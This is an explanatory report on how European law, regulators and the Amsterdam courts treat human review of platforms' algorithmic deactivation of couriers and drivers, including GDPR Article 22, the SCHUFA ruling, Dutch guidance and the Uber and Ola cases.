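# Human review of algorithmic management decisions in platform work

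## What is algorithmic management in platform work?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. It is most developed on platforms, the companies such as Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo that organise paid work through an app or website. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a paper on gig work in India, repeats a common definition with five features: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment of performance, automatic implementation of decisions, contact with a system instead of a human, and low transparency. European courts, regulators and lawmakers have tried to restore human involvement in at least the most serious decisions, especially the decision to close a worker's account.

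The legal definition in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is a little wider, covering software that supports a significant decision as well as software that makes one. The rules therefore still apply to a platform if an employee confirms what the software proposes.

Nobody knows exactly how many people work this way. The usual figure for the EU, about 43 million, is a forecast that the Council of the EU publishes and Human Rights Watch still used in November 2026. It comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated that there were 28.3 million platform workers and projected 43 million by 2025. Wray (2025), in *Which workers in Europe are vulnerable to Uberisation?*, a report for the European Trade Union Confederation, considers both numbers much too high. The 28.3 million came from a largely self-selecting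 online survey, which probably included too many people who already work online. The forecast for drivers and couriers applied the growth of ride-hailing in Lithuania and France to other kinds of work and other countries.

Estimates of the number of platform workers vary widely. A household survey by the Commission's Joint Research Centre found roughly 430,000 in Germany, where the 2021 study had found 3.8 million. A telephone survey by the European Trade Union Institute in 14 countries implies 12.1 million across the EU, about 3.1 million of them with platform work as their main job. The range from representative surveys is more trustworthy than the 43 million. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* (2026) puts that range at 2 to 5 per cent of EU employment, about the scale of temporary agency work.

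### A courier's week

A hypothetical courier rides full time in a European city. Her week is a composite of several platforms' practices, because platforms differ in their rules and change them often.

On Monday she needs access to work. Some apps let couriers start whenever they like, a model that Glovo's *Privacy Statement for Riders* in Italy calls "free login". Other apps offer shifts, and software determines who chooses first. Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, used to work this way. In 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that the company scored its riders and ranked them for priority in booking time slots. The slots usually lasted an hour, according to LexBlog's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* (2021). A low score can hurt a courier even if no one announces a punishment. AlgorithmWatch's *How to unionize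 when your boss is an algorithm and you’re self-employed*, on Foodora couriers in Finland, compares having a low score when few shifts are available to a suspension.

Once a courier is online, the software offers her jobs. Glovo bases its offers on her location, her type of vehicle, the estimated delivery time, and the volume and weight of the order. According to Wolt's *Algorithmic Transparency*, the company offers each job to one courier at a time, and the courier may accept or reject it. She doesn't know how a rejection will affect her later offers. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a paper on food delivery, describes couriers who respond to this uncertainty by accepting orders selectively and adjusting their routes.

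Software also calculates workers' pay. At Glovo the calculation may depend on deliveries, distance or hours, according to the contract. Uber describes two methods in its privacy notice for drivers and delivery people, updated in August 2026. In some cities it pays a base fare plus rates for time and distance. In others its algorithms calculate a price from factors such as driving conditions and demand, and the worker sees that price in advance.

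Workers are particularly suspicious of bonuses for reaching a target. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* reports a complaint from India that orders slow down just as a worker nears the target. Workers believe this is a deliberate trick but cannot check. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, similarly claims in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that drivers who turned down too many rides got fewer offers or lost their connection to the app. Uber told Swissinfo that it is "completely false" that it adjusts prices or rides to a driver's individual behaviour.

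Customers do part of the supervising. After an Uber trip, passenger and driver rate each other from 1 to 5, and future passengers see the driver's average. *When Data Becomes Judgment* notes that ratings and complaints affect a courier's income, future orders and job security. Uber also collects data on harsh braking, speeding and phone handling. It uses such data to identify unsafe drivers, who may get a message about safer driving or lose their accounts.

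On Friday evening, the driver has to take a selfie in the app before she can go online. Uber calls this a Real-Time ID Check. Where the law allows it, facial recognition software compares the selfie with her profile photo. A mismatch triggers a flag, a software signal that an account may involve fraud, poor ratings or another breach. *Driver access to the platform*, Uber's 2023 presentation for officials in Minnesota, lists other causes of flags, such as altered documents, accounts shared by several people, and several devices online at once under one account.

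Suppose our courier's phone is failing and she logs in on a second one while the first is still connected. She has done nothing dishonest, but this could look like two people using one account, and on Saturday morning she can't log in.

### Why deactivation is the gravest case

Deactivation means closing a worker's account, either temporarily (a suspension) or permanently. A bad job offer takes up a few minutes of a courier's time and a low score may lose her a shift, but deactivation immediately stops all her income from the platform. Even when a suspension ends in her favour, she loses days of earnings unless the platform compensates her.

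Dismissal law in most European countries requires employers to have a reason for dismissing an employee and to give notice, and a court can examine both. These protections usually don't apply to platform workers, because platforms typically engage them as self-employed. Wray finds that workers have little recourse when a platform sanctions or deactivates them. *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool for estimating the wages deactivated drivers lost, describes deactivation as algorithmic firing, even though the workers are supposedly independent.

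Some of these workers are self-employed only on paper. The European Commission has estimated that platforms misclassify about one in five, according to Human Rights Watch. These workers may already have a right to an employee's protection, but to claim it they would first have to establish that they are employees.

Ben Ali sometimes drove 60 to 70 hours a week and says he made less than €6 an hour. In 2019 he helped to organise large protests by French drivers. Afterwards he lost access to the app without explanation, which he calls "the equivalent of being fired". He believed that an algorithm had made the decision, but the timing might also suggest that a person removed him because of the protests. He could not tell which from the app.

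Platform workers differ in how much they lose when their accounts are closed. In a recent Joint Research Centre survey cited by Eurofound, only about 20 per cent of platform workers had platform work as their main job. Losing an account can leave a full-time courier unable to pay the rent, while it may be a nuisance for a student with another source of income.

### Why platforms automate these decisions

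The most obvious reason platforms use algorithmic management is scale. Uber serves millions of users a day, and dispatchers could not match that many drivers and passengers by hand. Platforms also have many worker accounts to supervise, because registering another self-employed worker costs them almost nothing, as Wray points out, and a surplus of workers keeps waiting times short for customers. This growth gives them a strong incentive to automate supervision as well.

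Platforms also face fraud. Workers and outsiders submit forged documents, take over other people's accounts or open duplicates, and people who have lost an account try to return under another name. Glovo looks for riders who manipulate their sessions or location. In food delivery, some account holders rent their accounts to undocumented migrants for a share of the earnings. A single selfie at registration would not catch this, so platforms repeat the check. Account renting also makes wrongful deactivations hard to see from outside, because a renter and a legitimate account holder whose face the software fails to recognise can trigger the same flag.

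In ride-hailing, passenger safety is another reason to act quickly, because a background check on the account holder does not protect passengers if somebody else is driving. Software can also protect drivers. Some Indian platforms log them off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue, according to a stakeholder in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*.

These are good reasons for blocking some accounts quickly, but much weaker reasons for leaving the final decision to software. If a passenger reports an assault, nobody would want the driver to keep working until an office opens on Monday. Once the platform has suspended the account, though, the immediate danger has passed, and a person has time to look at the evidence and hear the driver. The main remaining argument for automation is the cost of that person's time. When a food courier is suspected of a double login, even the case for blocking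 the account first is weaker.

### Human decision, human review and human oversight

Demands for "a human in the loop" can refer to very different jobs, and using one phrase for all of them confuses much of the argument over platforms.

In a human decision, a person decides before the measure takes effect. For example, Glovo says in its statement for Italian riders that when its systems detect possible fraud, a team member examines the case, emails the rider the details and asks for a response. A team member decides what to do about the account only after that. This is Glovo's own description of the process, so it doesn't show whether Glovo follows it.

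In a human review, a person re-examines a decision after it was made, usually because the worker contests it. For example, a driver can appeal after Uber closes her account, and an employee who then re-examines the case is carrying out a human review. Company language can mislead. Uber says that specialised support agents "manually review" documents and photos that its software has flagged, and that deactivation may follow if they find a problem. Because those agents act before the deactivation, they are making a human decision about it rather than a human review. But if the software has already suspended the driver while she waits for them, no person decided on the suspension.

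Human oversight concerns the system as a whole. People monitor and evaluate how it treats workers, and they can have it changed. The European Union directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of the system's decisions at least every two years. If the evaluators find that the selfie check locks out one ethnic group far more often than others, they can press for a different check or for none. But this doesn't help our courier, who can't log in this Saturday, unless somebody also reopens her case.

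A human review is substantive if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them when warranted. It is formal, or rubber-stamping, if it exists on paper or in a workflow but has no real influence on the outcome. The same test is useful for assessing human decisions.

In the courier's case, a substantive reviewer could look at the login records, ask her about the second phone and restore the account. A formal reviewer might see only the words "account sharing", have a few seconds to decide and lack permission to overrule the software. The company's records would show a human reviewer in both cases.

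The result of one case doesn't show which of the two kinds of review took place, since a careful reviewer will also uphold the deactivation of a real fraudster. Showing that requires evidence of what reviewers can see and do, and of how often they change outcomes over many cases. It also matters whether workers learn that they can complain, because even an excellent reviewer can't help a courier who never writes in. Foodinho sent deactivated couriers standard messages that left out their right to contest the decision, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*.

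### Why data protection law came first

Ben Ali wanted proof that an algorithm had cut him off, and he turned first to France's data protection authority. Labour law, the more obvious source of help with a lost job, mostly protects people in an employment relationship, and the platforms denied that there was one. A driver would have had to win that argument before a court considered the dismissal.

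The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018, protects people whose personal data a company processes, whatever their contract. It gives them the right to obtain their data, and Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. But Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who helped drivers across Europe request their data, told Swissinfo that even finding out where to send a request was a challenge, and that Uber's answers were often incomplete.

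Regulators could also act, and LexBlog describes the Garante's 2021 decision against Foodinho as the first of its kind on the algorithmic management of gig workers. *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, from the digital rights network EDRi, treats the GDPR and labour law as tools to use together. The directive is similar in that its rules on algorithmic management also protect people without an employment contract.

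This route is limited by its origin. A labour court can ask whether the employer had a good enough reason to dismiss someone, whereas Article 22 concerns how the decision was made, particularly whether a person took a meaningful part in it. A platform could meet this requirement and still deactivate a courier for a reason that no labour court would accept from an employer.

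## When does human involvement count as meaningful under data protection law?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It therefore covers the deactivation of a worker's account only if there was a decision, software made it without meaningful human involvement, and the effect on the worker was serious enough.

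There is rarely any doubt that a deactivation is serious. In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 that give the denial of an employment opportunity as an example of a significant effect, which fits a closed account. A single bad job offer would hardly qualify, and a low score that leaves a courier with fewer shifts week after week falls somewhere in between. It is usually harder to establish whether software decided alone, because the platform can often point to an employee who looked at the case.

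The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three situations in which software may still decide alone: when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law permits it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for a platform, because a courier who must tick a box to keep earning has little freedom to refuse. The contract exception is more promising, because a platform could argue that it can't serve thousands of couriers and customers without automatic fraud checks. But under the guidelines, automation isn't "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well, and a check by an employee may be one.

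Selfie checks that rely on facial recognition use biometric data, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. A platform that lets this software suspend drivers without human involvement therefore also needs the drivers' explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. When a law permits the automated decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not apply if a human makes a meaningful decision before a courier loses her account. If software has lawfully closed the account, she can demand a human review afterwards.

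A worker is also entitled to more information when software alone made the decision. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her the right to a copy of her personal data either way. For solely automated decisions, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. A platform that can show real human involvement has no clear duty to provide this extra information, which is another reason to examine claims of human involvement closely.

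### From the "token gesture" to SCHUFA

According to the authorities' guidelines, "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (the controller is the company that decides how and why to use the data). An employee who routinely applies the software's result without any actual influence on it doesn't count. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

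The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

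The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but could have refused to explain because it hadn't made the decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

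If a platform's software flags 1,000 accounts for fraud in a month and staff close 990 of them, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the flag may already be the decision and that staff only carry it out. The fit isn't perfect, because a platform usually produces the flag and closes the account itself, so there is no gap in legal protection between two companies. But the Court read "decision" broadly and looked at how far the outcome depended on the software, and both points seem to apply equally within one company.

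The Court's test concerns reliance, and a 99 per cent agreement rate is only evidence of it. If the staff checked the login records and heard from the worker in all 1,000 cases, and the software is very accurate, they could close 990 accounts without relying much on the flag. A platform with such a rate should have to show what its staff did.

Advice from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2024), suggests a lawful use for such flags. The AP is the lead data protection regulator for Uber in the EU because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Under the advice, which the AP wrote for public bodies, they may use software to select risky cases so that a person can assess whether to take action. They must first examine the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. If a platform followed the same approach, it could investigate an account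 because of a fraud flag, but a person would have to assess the case before the account was closed.

### Explanations and trade secrets

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result.

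Telling a deactivated courier only that "we detected signs of fraud" would fall short of this standard. It would be much more useful to tell her that two phones had been online under her account at the same time, and that one phone alone would not have triggered the flag. Hogan Lovells reports that, under the AP's draft guidelines, such explanations should enable people to check whether the data are accurate and lawful, and to use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

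Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to give explanations. The Court didn't dismiss this concern, but it required the company to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Platforms have a stronger case for secrecy than most companies, because a precise account of how they detect fraud would also help fraudsters. That may justify withholding an exact threshold, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell a courier what she is accused of doing.

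### The Dutch guidance

On 23 July 2025, the AP published guidance on how companies can organise good human involvement. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Netherlands*, the final text covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft of March 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), used the same four headings. The following examples come from that draft, which the AP offered as a tool for organisations, warning that not every question in it would suit every process.

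On people, the AP focuses mainly on what an employee can contribute that software can't. In one example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, which is closer to platform work, a delivery service's software uses ratings to select customer complaints for investigation, and an employee checks whether each complaint is specific and serious enough or may be an attempt to harass the delivery person. To do this well, assessors need a general understanding of the software and should be able to decide without it. The organisation can test them by having them judge some cases before they see the software's output and then comparing the results.

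Poor design can prevent even a competent assessor from reviewing a case properly. A risk score in red suggests fraud before she has read anything, and she can't tell from a bare score of 0.5 what it is based on. If she sees the label "potential fraudster" first, it will influence how she reads the rest. If she can only choose "yes" or "no", she can't choose a solution in between, such as a warning. The AP suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag to the cases under review, so that assessors can't assume that every case is suspicious.

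Process covers timing, workload and authority. Involvement is less meaningful if the assessor only checks a finished result, although the AP accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. It sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against targets and daily quotas. Assessors must also be able to overrule the software in practice. The AP describes a manager who immediately sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to change anything in the system. Fear of punishment can also deter assessors from overruling the software, as it did at Polish employment offices, where staff rarely corrected it.

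Governance measures are meant to keep responsibility with the organisation instead of the assessor. The AP recommends that organisations write down who intervenes and when, train these people, and track how often they reject the software's result. It also proposes that organisations plant misleading data or wrong results to test whether assessors notice. Such monitoring may make assessors less willing to question the software if they feel watched.

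For a platform that closes workers' accounts, the guidance can be reduced to these questions:

1. Did a person examine the case before the worker lost access, or only afterwards?
2. Could that person see the underlying records and the worker's own account of events, or only the flag?
3. Could they ask for missing information and correct wrong data?
4. Did they know what triggers the flag and how often it is wrong?
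5. How much time did they have, and did they have to meet a quota?
6. Could they restore the account themselves, without fearing punishment for doing so?
7. How often do reviewers overrule the software, and do they catch errors that the platform plants?
8. Who answers for wrongful deactivations and changes the system when the same error recurs?

The override rate in question 7 is easy to misread, though it is the figure outsiders will most want. Suppose reviewers reverse one of 1,000 fraud flags. If 50 of the flags were wrong, the reviewers have left at least 49 honest workers without access. If only one was wrong and they found it, they made no mistakes. Planted errors can distinguish the two situations because the platform knows the right answer in advance. A regulator would learn more from the results of such tests than from the override rate alone.

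The list can't prove compliance with Article 22, and neither can official lists. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, published a self-assessment checklist on human oversight in May 2026 but cautions that it is not a formal compliance tool (EDPS, 2026).

### Objections in the consultation

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises the consultation responses without naming the respondents. Many respondents wanted more legal certainty and asked what legal status the document would have, what exactly a "decision" is, and when a decision significantly affects somebody. The final guidance left the last two questions open. In the accompanying press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP promised further work on what "significantly affected" means.

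Some respondents doubted that a person can meaningfully intervene when software finds patterns too complex to explain. Others pointed to techniques for explaining such results. For deactivations, the difficulty depends largely on why the worker was flagged. A reviewer can check login records for two phones online at once without understanding the software. But if the only reason is a high fraud score drawn from hundreds of signals, the reviewer may have no particular fact to check, which makes the doubt about meaningful intervention much harder to answer.

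Another group argued that software shouldn't present the assessor with a final decision, and that people should be involved earlier. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) made a related point in its published response, saying that the mere presence of a human is not enough.

The most uncomfortable objection was that assessors may be blamed for errors because their names are on the decisions, even though those errors often result from broader choices, such as which software to buy or how many cases to assign to each employee. Respondents warned that an assessor's involvement can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone accountable. They proposed a clearer division of responsibility, a senior person in charge of the whole process at larger organisations, and a way for assessors to record their disagreement with the software. These measures are sensible, but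 a company could adopt all of them and still give its assessors far too little time.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The article would set out when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three permitted situations and the right to human intervention afterwards would remain. However, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

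In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) considers this the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. A good argument for it is that a person could in theory make almost any decision that software makes, so companies could hardly ever use the contract exception if that possibility alone ruled out automation.

EDRi (2026) and AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticise the shift away from a general ban with limited exceptions. The new meaning of "necessary" probably matters more to platform workers than this change in form. For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases, including that of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. As the German outlet Netzpolitik reports in *Workplace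 Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. It could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if an employee could have decided instead.

If that argument succeeded, a platform could let software close the account and offer the driver only a human review afterwards. The study also warns that companies could more easily refuse a worker who requests personal data to gather evidence for an employment dispute. But the Omnibus does not amend the Platform Work Directive, so the directive's separate rules on deactivation would still apply.

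The proposal has changed considerably since then. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had dropped the changes to Article 22. By May 2026, according to Barczentewicz, a milder rewrite of the article had returned. This version kept the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the point about necessity to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but isn't itself binding. It also tasked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, with specifying criteria for these decisions.

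The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Press coverage such as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* discusses cookies, research and incident reporting but not Article 22, so it doesn't show whether the May compromise survived unchanged.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its own position. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, which the campaign group noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026). Negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament adopts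 a position, which was still pending on 24 November 2026, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The original Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a new text.

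## What did the Amsterdam courts decide about Uber and Ola?

From 2020 onwards, drivers for Uber and for Ola, a ride-hailing company from India, tested these rules in the courts of Amsterdam. Most of them were British. They sued in the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam and the Ola company responsible for their data was also Dutch. They had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021), James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action. They had just won a landmark case in the UK Supreme Court.

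There were four cases, and press reports sometimes run them together.

| Case | Drivers | What they wanted | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber reinstatement | Five British, one Dutch | Their accounts back | 2021: default order to reopen the accounts |
| Uber deactivations | Four, from London, Birmingham and Lisbon | Data and an explanation of the deactivations | 2021: the court accepts that people were involved. 2023: three drivers win on appeal, one loses |
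| Uber data access | Six | Personal data and information on job matching, prices and ratings | 2021: partial success. 2023: the appeal court grants much more |
| Ola data access | Three | Personal data and information on automated decisions | 2021: Ola must explain pay deductions. 2023: it must also explain fraud scores and job allocation |

The last three cases went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided them all on 4 April 2023. The deactivation judgment is numbered ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, the Uber data-access judgment ends in 796 and the Ola judgment in 804. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a set of case summaries, appears to swap 793 and 796. Its summary of the deactivation case also ends with the statement that "all cases involved meaningful human intervention". This contradicts the court's reasoning as described in the same summary, and is hard to reconcile with any other account.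 It resembles the 2021 result, which the Court of Appeal overturned.

### The order to reinstate six drivers

Drivers won more in the reinstatement case than in any other, although it was the case in which the court examined the least. Butler (2021) reported for the Guardian, in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*, that the drivers argued Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud because of mistaken information from its technology. They also said Uber had given them no proper evidence.

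In a judgment published on 14 April 2021, the District Court concluded that the drivers' deactivations could count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 and should be reversed. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber had one week to reopen the accounts and had to pay €3,536.89 in costs.

But Uber had not taken part in the case. The company said that it had learned of the case only the week before and that the default judgment was "automatic and not considered", as quoted in IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. That description served Uber's interests, but it is largely accurate. If a defendant doesn't appear, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it finds the claim unlawful or unfounded. The court therefore never tested the drivers' version against Uber's.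 Uber told the broadcaster ITV that it never deactivates an account without a human examining the algorithm's decision, but nobody had made that argument at the hearing.

Uber planned to contest the judgment, according to the human resources news site UNLEASH (2021). The order doesn't show whether any of the six drivers worked for Uber again. It is useful mainly because it shows that a court that finds a breach of Article 22 can order a platform to reopen an account within days.

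### The rulings of March 2021

A month earlier, on 11 March 2021, the same court had decided the other three cases after hearing both sides. The drivers did much worse in those cases on the question of human involvement.

In the deactivation case, four former drivers said that Uber had closed their accounts after flagging them for "fraudulent activity". They denied the fraud. ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm* reported that the union also complained that Uber had not shown the drivers its supposed evidence, given them a chance to appeal, or reported the alleged fraud to the police. An Uber spokesperson, quoted in TechHQ's *Uber’s automated dismissals*, replied that the company had deactivated these drivers "only" after "manual reviews by our specialist team".

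The court accepted Uber's description of a human investigation because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts generally treat uncontested facts as established. It therefore found that software had not decided alone and that Article 22 did not apply. However, the court ordered Uber to reveal the data behind two of the four deactivations, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

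In the Uber data-access case, the court did not find that the automated dispatch of rides had a legal or similarly significant effect on drivers. It ordered Uber to be more transparent about its monitoring systems, including its selfie check, but allowed it to blur the start and end points of trips.

The only decisions that the court found to be solely automated were the penalties Ola deducted from drivers' earnings. Ola's own explanation showed no human involvement before a deduction, and losing pay was serious enough to meet the test in Article 22. The court therefore ordered Ola to explain how it reached these decisions.

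In March 2021, only the drivers whose pay Ola had docked could rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The drivers whose accounts Uber had taken away could not, although theirs was the more serious penalty. The court relied on each company's own description of its process and did not compare the companies' reviewers. Uber had said that people investigated, which the drivers had not contradicted, while Ola had described a process without people.

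Drivers' organisations complained that the rulings "unduly restrict the rights of drivers", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, because drivers had to show that an automated decision had affected them before they could demand transparency about it. Claimants normally have to prove what they allege, but this is nearly impossible for a driver who sees only a message on a phone. Only Uber knows who read the file, how long they spent on it and what power they had to disagree, and the driver wanted the information partly to find this out.

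### How Uber closed an account

On appeal the drivers did dispute Uber's description, and Uber had to be more specific. The account below combines what the law firm BDK Advokati reports in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* with WageIndicator's summary. It is the process as Uber described it:

1. Fraud software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to drivers' activity and produced a signal of possible fraud.
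2. Uber warned the driver and temporarily blocked the account.
3. One or more employees of a risk team in Krakow, Poland, investigated the signal by hand.
4. Internal protocols told these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances besides the software's information, so that they could confirm or rule out fraud.
5. Two members of the team made the final decision.
6. Uber informed the driver that it had closed the account for fraud, and that the decision was final.

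If this is accurate, a person at Uber made the decision before each permanent deactivation, and a second person checked it. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The court reached this conclusion partly because Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions or what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side before the final decision, and the messages they received gave no details of what they had supposedly done. It also had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after the temporary block and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

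The last point is probably the most useful for judging other platforms. Uber could have produced a few anonymised cases in which a driver had explained a suspicious pattern and got the account back. Such cases would have shown that the process could change the outcome, though they would not have proved that the team treated these three drivers properly.

The court also found that Uber had profiled the drivers by using data about them to analyse or predict their performance, reliability and behaviour. Uber had not sufficiently disputed this. The court readily accepted that the effect on the drivers was serious. They had lost income and could no longer earn back what they had invested in the work. The accusation itself might do further damage, for example to a driver's taxi licence. In an email of 4 August 2020, Uber had mentioned that it might notify the police in certain circumstances.

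The claimants' side describes the ruling in stronger terms than the court's words support. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) calls the deactivations "robo-firing" and says that platforms have built systems "with no humans in the loop". But the passage it quotes from the judgment refers to "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention". The court found that Uber had failed to prove meaningful human involvement. That could be because a team in Krakow approved whatever the software proposed, or because the team reviewed cases carefully but Uber documented its work badly or preferred not to disclose it.

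An undated job advertisement, Uber's *Risk and Compliance Specialist*, suggests that the company does employ human reviewers. The job is in the Krakow office, and 90 per cent of the working time would go to manual, case-by-case reviews of workers' accounts. Six months of experience in fraud or compliance investigation is "a big plus". The stated purpose of the reviews is to find illegitimate and high-risk activity, and the advertisement also mentions preventing fraud and limiting financial losses. This is a reasonable purpose for a fraud team, but an employee whose job is to catch fraud may not look as hard for an innocent explanation. The advertisement gives no indication of how many cases a reviewer handles in a day or how often reviewers clear someone.

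The distance between the drivers and the office that made the decisions seems the least important part of the problem, though Worker Info Exchange emphasizes it. An employee in Krakow can telephone a driver in Birmingham, but for three of the four drivers the court saw no sign that anyone had called.

### The driver who got an interview

Uber said that the remaining driver, called plaintiff 3 in the summaries, had a personal interview before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. Uber's message to the driver had also described the behaviour that led to the decision. The court considered the interview enough to make actual human intervention plausible, so the driver lost the claim under Article 22.

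This result is sensible, though limited. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software doesn't have, and it gives the worker a chance to correct a mistake before losing the account permanently. The hypothetical courier with the failing phone would have needed about five minutes to explain the problem.

The interview is weaker evidence of substantive human involvement than it may appear, because the employee may have already made up her mind or may have had no authority to overrule the software. To judge whether it mattered, one would want to know what the driver said and whether any answer could have prevented the deactivation. The court did not need to go that far, because it asked only whether human intervention was sufficiently plausible, and nobody disputed that the interview took place. Platforms might respond to this ruling by listening to their workers, or just by holding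 a short call before each deactivation and keeping a record of it.

Because the decision about the interviewed driver was not solely automated, that driver also lost the claim to an explanation of the software's logic. The other three drivers, whom nobody had interviewed, could demand that explanation, even though the same fraud software may have started all four cases.

Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three appeal rulings. The court admitted that the Dutch text of Article 15 could be read to cover decisions in which software only assists, but it preferred a narrow reading based on the English and French versions. Metikoš finds those versions just as open to a broad reading. He also points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. He finds the court's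 view understandable because the provision is so unclear. But he objects that, in practice, software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation.

He is right that, in practice, a worker who cannot find out what the software contributed will struggle to argue that the human contribution was a formality.

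### What an explanation must contain

The court required Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had taken into account and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", meaning roughly how much each kind of factor counts, without the full formula. Some scholars had argued that Article 15 entitles people to less than this, only a general description of how a system works, available before it makes any decision. In the Ola judgment, the court added that the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision.

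Both companies answered that this would expose trade secrets. Uber warned that fraudsters could use the information to get around its checks and that competitors could profit from it. The court held that the GDPR's own exception limits the right to a copy of personal data but doesn't remove the right to information about automated decisions. Dutch law allows a company to refuse a request in order to protect the rights of others, but only as far as refusal is necessary and proportionate, and the court found that a complete refusal didn't meet either condition.

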